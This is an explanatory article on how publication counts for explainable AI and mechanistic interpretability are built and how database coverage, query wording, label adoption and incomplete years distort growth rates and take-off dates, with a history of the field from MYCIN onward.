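# Publication growth in explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability: what the counts show and how they mislead

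## What is being counted, and how a take-off is dated

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people, and databases index much of it under that label. A typical method gives each input a score for how much it mattered to one decision. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the scores might show that two missed payments counted heavily against the applicant and that a long employment record counted slightly in favour. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such scores. They can do so without examining the model's internals, by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

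Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a language model doing arithmetic. The model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, carry the relevant data from early layers to late ones, and a group of later modules turns the data into the answer. Researchers find such pathways by patching. They run the model on a question it gets right, run it again on a corrupted version of the question, and copy pieces of internal activity from the first run into the second. If a copied piece restores the right answer, it is probably part of the pathway.

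A pathway of this kind is a circuit, a connected part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Circuits are built from features, which are properties that the network represents in its internal activity, such as a curve in an image. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features at once, which makes circuits hard to interpret. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set, so that people can interpret them. All of these terms are awkward to search for, because "circuit" and "feature" are everyday words in electronics and statistics, and machine-learning researchers used sparse autoencoders for other purposes years before anyone applied them to language models.

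The boundary between the two fields is also unclear. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI. They reserve "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, but many papers use the words interchangeably. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" will therefore miss a paper on circuits that never uses the phrase, even if everyone agrees it explains an AI system.

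### How a count is made

A count begins with a bibliographic database, a searchable index of publications with its own rules for what it includes. The analyst writes a query specifying the exact search terms, the fields where they must appear (title, abstract, keywords) and any filters by year, language or document type, then sorts the results by year of publication. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, searched Scopus on 17 April 2025 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", limited the years to 2015–2025 and included preprints. Other researchers would need these details to reproduce their numbers.

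Recall is the share of relevant papers that a query finds, and precision is the share of found papers that are relevant. Both measures also apply to predictions. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested a rule for predicting which AI research topics would surge. The rule flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them surged, so its precision was 27%. In all, 30 topics surged, so its recall was 19 out of 30, or 63%.

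Raising a search's precision usually lowers its recall, and vice versa. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for the bare phrase "mechanistic interpretability", precision was poor, especially in the medical database PubMed. Most of the results there concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine; one paper combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Adding "neural networks" to the query excluded relevant papers. Any search for the name will miss some relevant work, because many researchers do this work without knowing what others call it. Probing, which trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information is there, is older than the label, but researchers now often class it as mechanistic.

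Low recall does not distort a growth rate if recall stays constant. A query that finds half the relevant papers every year halves every count but does not change the growth rate. If a growing share of authors use the label the query searches for, however, recall rises and the count grows faster than the research does.

### What the databases hold

Scopus, which belongs to the publisher Elsevier, covers journals, books, book series and conference papers. An outside board chooses the journals and other serials, and about one in six suggested titles is accepted, according to Elsevier's *Scopus Content*. Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide*, with figures from March 2023, states that conference coverage concentrates on fields such as computer science and engineering, and that Scopus leaves out meeting abstracts and book reviews. Indexers also attach standard subject terms to most titles to improve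 recall, so a search that includes those terms can return a paper whose authors never used the phrase. A Scopus search can now include preprints from seven servers, but only from 2017 onward. A series that includes preprints therefore gains a new kind of document in the same year that the label "explainable AI" began to spread, which makes the take-off harder to date.

Clarivate's Web of Science is more selective. Its Core Collection combines separate indexes, including one for conference proceedings that, according to Clarivate, has more than 14 million records going back to 1990. The Core Collection excludes preprints. According to Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index*, preprints have their own database, and a search of "All Databases" leaves them out unless the user switches them on. Institutions subscribe to different parts of the Core Collection, so two people can run the same query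 in Web of Science and search different collections.

Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, matched individual documents from 2008 to 2017 across Scopus and Web of Science. Scopus held 27 million, the part of Web of Science available to their centre held 23 million, and almost 18 million were in both. Nearly every journal article in their Web of Science data was also in Scopus, but each dataset had many proceedings papers that the other lacked. The overlap in proceedings papers matters most for counting AI research, which often appears at conferences.

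The size of these gaps depends on the sample. In *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023), Scopus lacked 123 of the 2,088 conference papers that Google Scholar had, about 6%. In *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Web of Science lacked 11.6% of highly cited documents in engineering and computer science, and Scopus lacked 2.5%. Across all subjects, documents were most often missing because the database did not yet cover the journal or conference in 2006 and added it only later. When a database adds a conference, the growth curve for a topic can rise suddenly even if researchers are not publishing more papers on it.

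Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, gathers records largely by software from publishers, preprint servers and the web. Because it includes preprints and has no selection board like that of Scopus, its counts are broader. Visser and colleagues did not examine it, but they did examine Microsoft Academic, which was compiled in a similar way and held 73 million documents from the decade they studied. They checked by hand 30 of those documents that had no match in Scopus, and found that 26 were scientific and four were not. Judging by that small sample, broad automatic coverage reduces precision, but not by much.

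arXiv is a repository rather than an index. Researchers post preprints there before peer review or without it, so it shows new work early and includes papers that no journal or conference ever accepts. It omits whatever authors choose not to post. Conference proceedings have the opposite character: the list of accepted papers is complete for its venue, and the total is known exactly, but everything turned down or published elsewhere is missing. Khanbayov and Kurban counted only main-track papers at five conferences and left out workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, where they acknowledge that new topics may appear first. Blogs and forums are a further gap. Much early work on mechanistic interpretability appeared there, and as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, research databases do not list it.

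Combining sources can count the same work more than once, since it may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) discusses double counting of work that appears in both proceedings and a journal, and Visser and colleagues note that many databases index several versions on purpose. Unless the analyst merges these versions, the field looks larger than it is. The choice of version can also change the year a paper is assigned to. A paper posted to arXiv in November and presented at a conference the following summer falls in one year if the preprint is counted and in the next if the conference paper is.

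### Growth rates and take-off dates

Yearly growth compares a year with the one before it:

yearly growth = (this year's papers − last year's papers) / last year's papers

Over a longer stretch, compound annual growth is the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first count, N1, to the last, N2, in T years:

compound annual growth = (N2 / N1)^(1/T) − 1

The doubling time restates that rate as the number of years a count needs to double:

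doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(N2 / N1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% growth a year, 100 papers become 110 and then 121, and the count doubles in a little over seven years. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) estimates that science as a whole grows by 4.1% a year and doubles in 17.3 years. That estimate is for the running total of everything published so far, not each year's output. A running total keeps rising even when yearly output falls, so the estimate is not directly comparable with a field's yearly counts.

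None of these formulas contains a take-off date, so an analyst needs a rule to set one. The invented series below shows how much the date depends on the rule.

| Year | Papers (invented) | Increase on previous year | Yearly growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 150% | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 60% | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 50% | 27 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 50% | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 122% | 85 |
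| 7 | 90 | 50 | 125% | 175 |
| 8 | 130 | 40 | 44% | 305 |

Take-off comes in year 2 if it means the first year in which output at least doubles, in year 4 if it means the first year with more than ten papers, and in year 7 if it means the largest yearly increase. These dates span five years even though all three definitions are applied to the same set of papers. Compound growth over the whole series is about 82% a year, with a doubling time of about 14 months, but these averages don't show that growth was slow in the middle years and slowed at the end. In year 8, annual output grew by 44% while the running total grew by 74%.

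The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the data. If the database had held three papers from year 1 instead of two, the first doubling would have moved from year 2 to year 6. A rule with a fixed threshold is sensitive to coverage, so if the database had held only half of these papers, the count would not have passed ten until year 6, though the largest increase would still have been in year 7. Dating the take-off by the largest increase is less sensitive to small errors, but it favours late dates, because the largest absolute increases in a growing field tend to come when the field is already big.

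Khanbayov and Kurban used a stricter rule for the surges mentioned above. A topic had to reach at least three times its 2022 count at some point in 2023–2025, and they considered only topics with at least ten papers in 2022, which rules out a rise from two papers to five. They fixed the threshold before scoring any topic, which guards against choosing a rule to suit a favoured date. The base year still matters. In the invented series, the field passes three times its year 4 count (36) in year 6, and three times its year 5 count (54) in year 7.

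### Growing totals and unfinished years

A field can publish more papers every year simply because research output is growing around it. Share of output, which is the field's papers divided by all papers in the same venues or database in the same year, corrects for this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI publications in computer science at roughly 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. A hypothetical topic that held exactly 1% of them throughout would have grown from 1,020 papers to 2,580, about two and a half times as many, with no change in its share. At the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, whose combined output grew about eightfold between 2017 and 2025, the same 1% would have grown from 24 papers to 198, enough to qualify as a take-off under most rules.

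A share of publications is only as reliable as the total used to calculate it. Stanford HAI takes papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue, and uses software to sort them by topic. AI makes up 40.9% of the computer science publications there, so 1% of AI research is about 0.4% of computer science. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a different total, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. The center identifies AI papers with software trained on arXiv's subject tags, and includes only papers with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data adds up country figures for its world total, so a paper with authors in two countries can be counted twice.

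The last year in almost any count is incomplete. Sometimes the search was run before the year ended, as with Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's figures for 2025, which stop in mid-April. In other cases, records arrive after the year ends. Our World in Data ends its series in 2024, though it updated the series in April 2026, and still warns that a lag leaves recent years incomplete. Stanford HAI adds that its latest figures by type of venue may be off, because papers often sit in a repository before a journal or conference publishes them.

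A partial year can shift a take-off date as well as distort the end of a curve. A search halfway through year 7 of the invented series that found 45 of that year's eventual 90 papers would have shown an increase of five over year 6. The field would have seemed to stall, and the largest yearly increase would have fallen in year 6. Bornmann and colleagues avoided this problem by searching Web of Science and Scopus in August 2019 and ending their series at 2018. Not every dip at the end of a curve comes from late records. Visser and colleagues found far fewer documents for 2017 than for earlier years in Microsoft Academic and suspected a lag, but a more recent copy of the data showed a similar drop, which they could not explain.

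## Before 2017: research on explanation under other names

Researchers built AI systems that could explain their conclusions more than 40 years before "explainable AI" became a common label. Most of that work appeared under other names, so the field's apparent starting date depends on which of those names a search includes.

### Expert systems

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used rules its developers had collected from human specialists to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes MYCIN as probably the first explainability method.

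MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a first-hand history of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in LISP code, the rule the program was currently using. The team then saw that showing the rule in English would partly tell a physician why the program was asking a question. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, included examples of this feature, and explanation was one of the main topics of the second, in 1975. In a later survey of 200 physicians, respondents ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

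*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's mature explanation system worked. MYCIN kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program would reply that it was trying to determine the organism's category. It then listed what it had already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and gave the rule it was applying: if the infection was also not caught in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again brought up the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW showed how the program had reached an earlier conclusion, and sometimes the answer was just that the physician had said so. By 1990 almost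 all commercial software for building expert systems offered explanations of this type.

MYCIN could display a rule but could not explain why the rule was true, because nobody had put that knowledge into the program. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) proposed recording the knowledge and reasoning behind a system's design so that its explanations could draw on them. *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991) describes the resulting framework, whose main prototype advised programmers on improving their LISP code. The work was part of a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which decades later ran a programme called XAI.

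Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the older literature for that later programme in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. They describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when expert systems fell out of favour and researchers produced little new work on explaining them. They include a histogram of the relevant papers they found, but its shape depends on where they looked. They call their review selective, and the 2019 version added nearly 200 references to the previous year's version. They also list a good deal of work from the winter years, on tutoring programs and on systems that reason with probabilities or from past cases.

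### Neural networks and fuzzy systems

During the same years, other researchers were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks. A trained network stores what it has learned as numbers, so it has no rule to print when someone types WHY. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, presented a way to derive if-then rules from a network. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used an algorithm called TREPAN, which queries the network and uses the answers to grow a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that a person can follow. In their experiments, the trees agreed closely with the networks and were still accurate and readable. LIME and SHAP also query a model, but they explain single decisions, while TREPAN approximates the whole network.

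By the mid-1990s there was enough of this work to need surveys. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that neural networks might never realise their full potential without "some form of explanation capability". Scott and colleagues had used the same term for the part of MYCIN that answered WHY and HOW. Rule extraction had its own workshop in 1996 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *The truth is in there* (1997) reported a "proliferation of techniques" and called for a rigorous taxonomy.

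Researchers working on fuzzy systems instead built models that people were supposed to be able to read from the start. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. A room at 24 °C might count as "warm" to degree 0.7 and "hot" to degree 0.2, so a controller would apply the rule "if the room is hot, run the fan fast" only weakly. Because the rules read as ordinary sentences, researchers long assumed that the systems were interpretable.

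*Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, by Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, divides the history of fuzzy systems research into three periods. Until 1990, researchers mostly wrote the rules by hand and seldom discussed interpretability, because they took it for granted. In the 1990s they began learning rules from data, which made the systems more accurate but the rules hard to read. From 2000 they tried to recover readability without losing too much accuracy. *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling*, by Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, sets out the methods for doing this, such as removing input variables and merging similar rules. It defines interpretability as a model's capability to express a system's behaviour in an understandable way, a definition that could appear in a recent paper on XAI.

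*Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* also counts the papers on this topic from 1983 to 2012, which never exceed 38 a year. The annual count grew roughly exponentially from the end of the 1990s until 2009, then fell, returning to its 2003 level in 2012. Records added late may explain part of the drop in the final year, but the decline began earlier. By this count, publication in one branch of the subject had already grown and declined before the surge in papers labelled "explainable AI".

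### The coining of "explainable AI"

The term "explainable AI" came from work on a computer game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, which the US Army used to train officers to command an infantry company of about 120 soldiers. The officer gave orders to platoons, and the game's AI broke each order into smaller tasks for squads and individual soldiers. As these routines grew more complicated, players found it harder to see how their orders had led to what the soldiers did, and some might blame the AI for their own failures.

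The developers therefore added a feature they called "Explainable AI (XAI)". While replaying a mission, the officer could click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The program looked up the answer in the mission log and inserted it into a prepared English sentence. Early versions also answered questions about smaller units, but the developers removed those questions, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

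This system had little in common with the methods now called explainable AI, because its tasks were hand-coded and it had no machine-learning model to explain. Its main weakness was the same as MYCIN's. It could report that a squad had to secure a building's perimeter before the assault, but could not explain why. Van Lent and colleagues name MYCIN and the Explainable Expert System among the projects that motivated theirs, along with Debrief, a 1994 system that let simulated pilots justify their actions. The word "explainable" had also appeared in the title of the paper by Neches and colleagues 19 years earlier. Applying the word to AI in general was new in 2004, as was the abbreviation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, an early reuse of the term by Lane, Core and colleagues, came from the same institute and had van Lent as a co-author.

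### Counting the older literature

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar (2018), in *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, tried to count this literature without relying on the new label. On 20 October 2017 they searched Scopus for documents with the stem "interpretab", "comprehensib", "understandab", "explainab" or "self-explanat" in the title or in the keywords, which could be supplied by authors or indexed automatically. The search returned 5,735 documents, and a histogram starting in 1960 showed significant growth from 2000.

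They then kept only documents from 2000 to 2017 in computer science, mathematics and engineering, which left 3,737, mostly from conference proceedings. Adding the stem "fuzz" to the query reduced the set to 1,054 documents, or 28%, though the abstract says "about one third". Three of the five most cited publications were also about fuzzy systems. The same researchers' earlier chapter counted far fewer fuzzy papers, at most 38 a year, which gives no more than 494 for 2000–2012. To reach 1,054, the remaining five years would need to average about 112 papers each. The Scopus query more likely included papers that the earlier count had left out, though a recovery that strong after the decline to 2012 is possible.

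The five stems match several subjects unrelated to explaining AI. In the study's keyword map, "understandability" is the second most prominent term, and the terms around it come from software engineering, where it describes how easily programmers can follow code. "Interpretability" also matches interpretability logic, a branch of mathematical logic, and the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which rates the quality of images. Restricting the search to three subject areas removes few of these papers, since software engineering and much work on imaging belong to computer science or engineering.

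Papers on self-explanation are harder to classify, and specialists compiling a history of XAI can disagree about whether they belong in it. The second most cited publication in the set, by Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger, is about a computer tutor that improves learning by having students explain the steps of a solution to themselves. Mueller and colleagues list a 2002 paper by Aleven and Koedinger, apparently this one, among examples of explainable tutoring systems, though it seems irrelevant because the student does the explaining.

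The query also misses relevant work. The stem "explainab" does not match "explanation", the usual word in the expert-systems literature, and papers on rule extraction often have titles about rules and networks. The table shows the results of matching the five stems against the titles of some of the works above.

| Work | Subject | Stem in title | Contains "explainable artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
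| Scott and colleagues | MYCIN | none | no |
| Neches and colleagues | expert systems | explainab | no |
| Andrews and colleagues | rule extraction | none | no |
| Craven and Shavlik | rule extraction | none | no |
| Casillas and colleagues | fuzzy systems | interpretab | no |
| van Lent and colleagues | military game | explainab | yes |

A paper without a stem in its title could still be counted if its keywords contained one. Even so, the pattern favours fuzzy systems over rule extraction, because only the fuzzy systems researchers had settled on the word "interpretability". Fuzzy logic may therefore be prominent in the results partly because of vocabulary.

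Alonso, Castiello and Mencar anticipated some of these objections. They write that they made the query very general on purpose, to give a broad picture of the field, and that they removed spurious information from the Scopus data. They ran a preliminary study in Web of Science and found the same main trends, with slight variations. This makes it less likely that Scopus's coverage produced the growth, but it doesn't show that the papers are relevant, because the same stems would also match papers on software engineering and image scales in Web of Science.

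Using 2000 as the take-off date has two other weaknesses. The study does not define significant growth, and it reports yearly counts without shares of total output, so some of the rise may reflect the growth of computer science.

### A renamed field or a new one

One interpretation is that the field already existed and "explainable AI" gave it a new name. The best evidence comes from expert-systems research, which shared people, problems and even a funder with later work on explainable AI. William Clancey worked on MYCIN's explanations in the 1970s and co-wrote the 2019 review for DARPA's XAI programme. The 2004 paper that introduced the label cites MYCIN as a motivation. Recent histories such as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) also start from MYCIN, but they are weaker evidence because they looked for precursors after the label had become popular.

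The other reading is that XAI is a new field and only looks older because broad queries collect unrelated papers that share its vocabulary. The 2018 study gives this some support. It mapped which researchers other papers tended to cite together. Fuzzy-logic researchers formed two compact clusters, separate from the other XAI researchers, who were loosely scattered. If these groups had been working on one shared problem, more papers should have cited them together. The study calls the separation unnecessary and urges the two communities to work together.

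The technical problem had also changed. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) points out that most machine-learning models, unlike early AI systems, are not directly interpretable. MYCIN's developers could translate a rule into English, whereas someone explaining a deep network must first work out what it is doing. Mueller and colleagues expected the newer researchers to have to relearn many lessons from the expert-systems era, which suggests that the older work was not guiding the new.

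If researchers were renaming existing work, part of the later surge would come from searches finding a larger share of the relevant papers rather than from new research. If the field was new, most of the papers found from before the surge would be false matches, and the growth from 2000 would be weak evidence about XAI.

Only some of the older work belongs to XAI. Explanation in expert systems and rule extraction from neural networks belong under almost any definition, and TREPAN would be considered an XAI method today. Interpretable fuzzy systems belong if the definition includes models that people can read without a separate explanation. Papers on software readability or image quality do not belong. The subject is clearly older than its name, but the evidence that it took off in 2000 is weak because nobody knows how much of the growth came from irrelevant papers.

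Reading a modest random sample of the 3,737 documents, drawn separately for each year, could narrow the uncertainty by showing what proportion are about explaining an AI system. If that proportion stayed steady, the growth from 2000 would be real even if many of the documents were irrelevant. The 2018 study reports no such check. Later counts in Web of Science search for the exact phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", which removes most of the false matches but also most of the work described here.

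## 2017 to 2025: the rise of papers labelled explainable AI

In Web of Science, the number of papers containing the exact phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" was close to zero until 2017 and had reached almost 2,000 a year by 2024. Some of that rise came from new research and some from changes in how authors name and index their papers.

### Early reports of growth

Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, published in September 2018, describes XAI as a "young and rapidly growing body of research". The growth was fast only in relative terms. Web of Science lists two papers with the full phrase for 2017 and 22 for all of 2018, so a count up to September 2018 would have included fewer than 30 papers.

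Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) charted the literature from 2012 to 2019 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. On 10 December 2019 they searched Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords for "interpretable artificial intelligence", "XAI" and "explainable artificial intelligence", and plotted each term separately. The chart has no printed values, but its scale ends at 200 works a year, so even the most common term returned no more than about 200 in any year. They concluded that a need for interpretable models was visible throughout the period, but that interest in techniques for explaining models spread through the research community only in 2017.

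The three counts cannot be added together, because an abstract containing "explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)" appears in two of them. The results for "interpretable artificial intelligence" depend on whether the search term is in quotation marks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who used quotation marks, found one paper with that phrase for 2019 in Web of Science. If Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched without them, Scopus would also have returned papers with the three words scattered through an abstract, which could explain why their chart shows a longer history.

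### The Web of Science series

The clearest yearly figures come from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search of Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence".

| Year | Papers | Average yearly growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, 2005, 2006 | 1 each year | – |
| 2017 | 2 | – |
| 2018 | 22 | 1,000% |
| 2022 | 934 | 155% |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 36% |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 54% |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 date from 8 May 2025, and the earlier ones come from a rougher search at the start of the project. The three isolated papers fall in the years when van Lent and colleagues had just coined the phrase, which then disappears from the results for ten years.

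From 2022 to 2024 the count slightly more than doubled:

doubling time = 2 × ln 2 / ln(1,963 / 934) ≈ 1.9 years

Between 2018 and 2022, the annual count of papers had doubled about every nine months. Growth was bound to slow, since four more years at that rate would have produced about 40,000 papers in 2026. But it sped up again after 2022, with the count rising by 340 papers in 2023 and by 689 in 2024. The 2024 figure may still be low because databases add some records late.

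"Interpretable machine learning" has a longer continuous history. It rose from 4 papers in 2014 to 960 in 2024, doubling about every 15 months. That rate is sensitive to the small starting number, and would be one doubling every 17 months if there had been eight papers in 2014. In 2018, "interpretable machine learning" and "interpretable artificial intelligence" together had 33 papers, more than "explainable artificial intelligence". In 2024, "explainable artificial intelligence" had twice as many papers as "interpretable machine learning", while "interpretable artificial intelligence" had 64.

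### Other searches, and whether growth is slowing

Other studies broadly agree on when the rise began, but their totals differ widely. *Exploring explainable AI* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,781 Scopus documents from 2004 to 2023. *The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Santana, Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that output stayed low until mid-2017 and accelerated from 2018.

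Celepkolu and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of 13,961 Web of Science records and found growth of around 62% from 2023 to 2024, as reported in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026). This is close to the 54% in the table, which suggests that the faster growth in 2024 was not specific to one phrase.

Shrinivasa and colleagues searched OpenAlex for "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" and "explainability", and found that output peaked in 2023 and 2024 and fell in 2025. They attribute the fall to papers that OpenAlex had not yet indexed, but their sample may also explain it. The search returned 3,000 documents, which cleaning reduced to 1,521 for the whole period from 2016. Web of Science has more papers than that for 2024 alone, under a narrower phrase, so the round 3,000 was probably a download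 limit. The 1,521 documents average 123 citations each, which suggests that the download favoured highly cited papers. Papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so they would be scarce in such a sample even if the field were still growing.

In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) used Scopus to count papers through 2025 with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 8,097 for 2025. The terms do not have to be next to each other, so the search also catches papers that use machine learning and happen to call their results interpretable. Palar and colleagues describe a marked rise since about 2018 and sustained momentum, but they plot the counts on a logarithmic scale, which makes it hard to tell whether growth in 2025 was 10% or 30%.

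Their comparison of the labels is also inconsistent. They write that "explainable" overtook "interpretable" in 2022 but give "interpretable" the highest count for 2025. They label the runner-up, with 7,767 papers, "interpretability", which is not one of their listed search terms. They may have meant "explainable", but then "explainable" would have been behind "interpretable" again in 2025.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) used the broadest query in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, after refining it for three months with a professional librarian. It searches titles and abstracts in Scopus for "XAI", or for words beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" within one word of "AI", "machine learning" or their variants. Even after excluding reviews, Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers from the past decade, about a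 quarter of them preprints.

Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) were much stricter in *Multiplex coupling*, accepting only English-language journal articles with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. Their Scopus search started at 2015, but the earliest of the 3,629 articles it returned dates from 2017.

| Study | Database | What the search accepts | Result |
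|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 in 2024 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Scopus | "explainable AI" or the full phrase | 4,781 for 2004–2023 |
| Aria and colleagues | Scopus | label in the title; English journal articles only | 3,629 for 2017–2025 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | four word stems near AI terms, or "XAI"; no reviews | 18,254 in about a decade |
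| Palar and colleagues | Scopus | "machine learning" and "interpretable" | 8,097 in 2025 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | four terms, probably with a download limit | 1,521 for 2016–2025, after cleaning |

Suh and colleagues found five times as many papers as Aria and colleagues in the same database and over roughly the same years. The difference comes from synonyms, conference papers, preprints and papers that mention the subject only in the abstract.

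Growth was much slower after 2022 than in the four years before, but it picked up again in 2024. The evidence for 2025 is weaker because Palar and colleagues' high count covers a much broader subject than papers labelled explainable AI, and the decline in the OpenAlex sample is probably an artefact.

### How the label changes the curve

A large part of the rise could come from researchers adopting a new label for the kind of work they already did. Suppose 10% of the relevant papers used the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2018 and 60% did in 2022. The count would have risen sixfold even if researchers had published the same number of relevant papers each year. The actual count rose about 42-fold, so under these invented percentages the number of relevant papers would have grown about sevenfold.

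Wider use of a label adds less to the count once the label is common. If 60% of relevant papers already had the phrase in 2022, wider use could have raised the count by at most two-thirds by 2024. The count more than doubled, so in that case at least some of the growth after 2022 came from additional papers.

The real percentages are unknown, but the label seems to have spread to existing lines of work. Only three of the ten most cited works in Shrinivasa and colleagues' sample have "explainable AI" or the full phrase in the title, and all three are surveys. The other seven include the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, one of the field's best-known methods, so a title search for the label would miss that paper.

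Fuzzy systems are another example. An IEEE conference on fuzzy systems is among the ten most common venues in Sharma and colleagues' data, with 57 documents. José Alonso, who counted papers on interpretable fuzzy systems before the surge, is among the most productive authors, with 17. These papers are new, but they partly continue older research under another name.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's series could also understate recent growth. Once readers know the term, an author may write only "XAI" or "explainable AI", and a search for the full phrase will miss the paper.

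Papers on the same subject use different terms, so a search for one term can miss some of them. In Web of Science, 1,963 papers from 2024 matched "explainable artificial intelligence" and 960 matched "interpretable machine learning". Depending on how many papers matched both, a search for at least one of the phrases would return between 1,963 and 2,923. A search for the first phrase alone could therefore miss up to a third of these papers.

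Applied papers also raise the count. A civil engineer might train a model to predict the strength of concrete, use SHAP to see which ingredients matter most, and add "explainable artificial intelligence" to the paper's keywords. The paper uses an explanation method but doesn't improve one. Whether it belongs in the count depends on whether the count is meant to measure the development of explanation methods or their use.

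Aria and colleagues' results suggest that such papers are common. They grouped 3,488 of their articles by shared keywords into 29 themes. The theme on explainability itself contains 312 articles, or 9%. Other themes include cybersecurity (305), brain tumours and medical imaging (190), remote sensing (183), climate and energy (159), financial fraud (124), COVID-19 (108) and concrete mixtures (25). These sizes are approximate, because repeated runs of the clustering gave only moderately similar results.

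They also grouped the articles by the works each one cites. Two articles with similar references were hardly more likely than a random pair to share keywords, as one would expect if researchers in unrelated fields were borrowing the same few methods. One group, which relies on methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, contributes to work on brain scans and plant diseases.

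Some of these applications now have their own bibliometric studies. Uysal Şahin and Akar (2025), in *The explainable AI (XAI) in healthcare*, mapped healthcare papers in Web of Science from 2018 to March 2025. *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) covers 90 articles from Scopus and Web of Science on subjects such as credit scoring and market prediction.

The label also does not show that anyone tested whether people understood the explanations. Suh and colleagues searched their 18,254 papers for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback". They read the 253 papers they found and judged that 128 had tested an explanation method with people. That is at least 0.7% of the total, since the search would miss a user study whose abstract described it in other words. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only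 7%.

### Other meanings of "XAI"

The abbreviation causes a separate problem because xAI is also the name of the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. Santana and colleagues examined Google Trends, which scores search interest from 0 to 100 relative to its peak. Interest in explainable AI was low in 2021, spiked briefly in 2023, and stayed at around 90 to 100 from 2025 into early 2026. But the fastest-rising related searches included "Elon Musk XAI", "Grok" and "XAI token", a cryptocurrency.

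Santana and colleagues interpret the high plateau as a sign that explainability had become an established concern, but they later attribute the recent spikes in searches for "XAI" mainly to the company of the same name and related topics. Their list of rising searches better supports the second explanation. They recommend searching for less ambiguous terms, such as "explainable AI" or "explainability".

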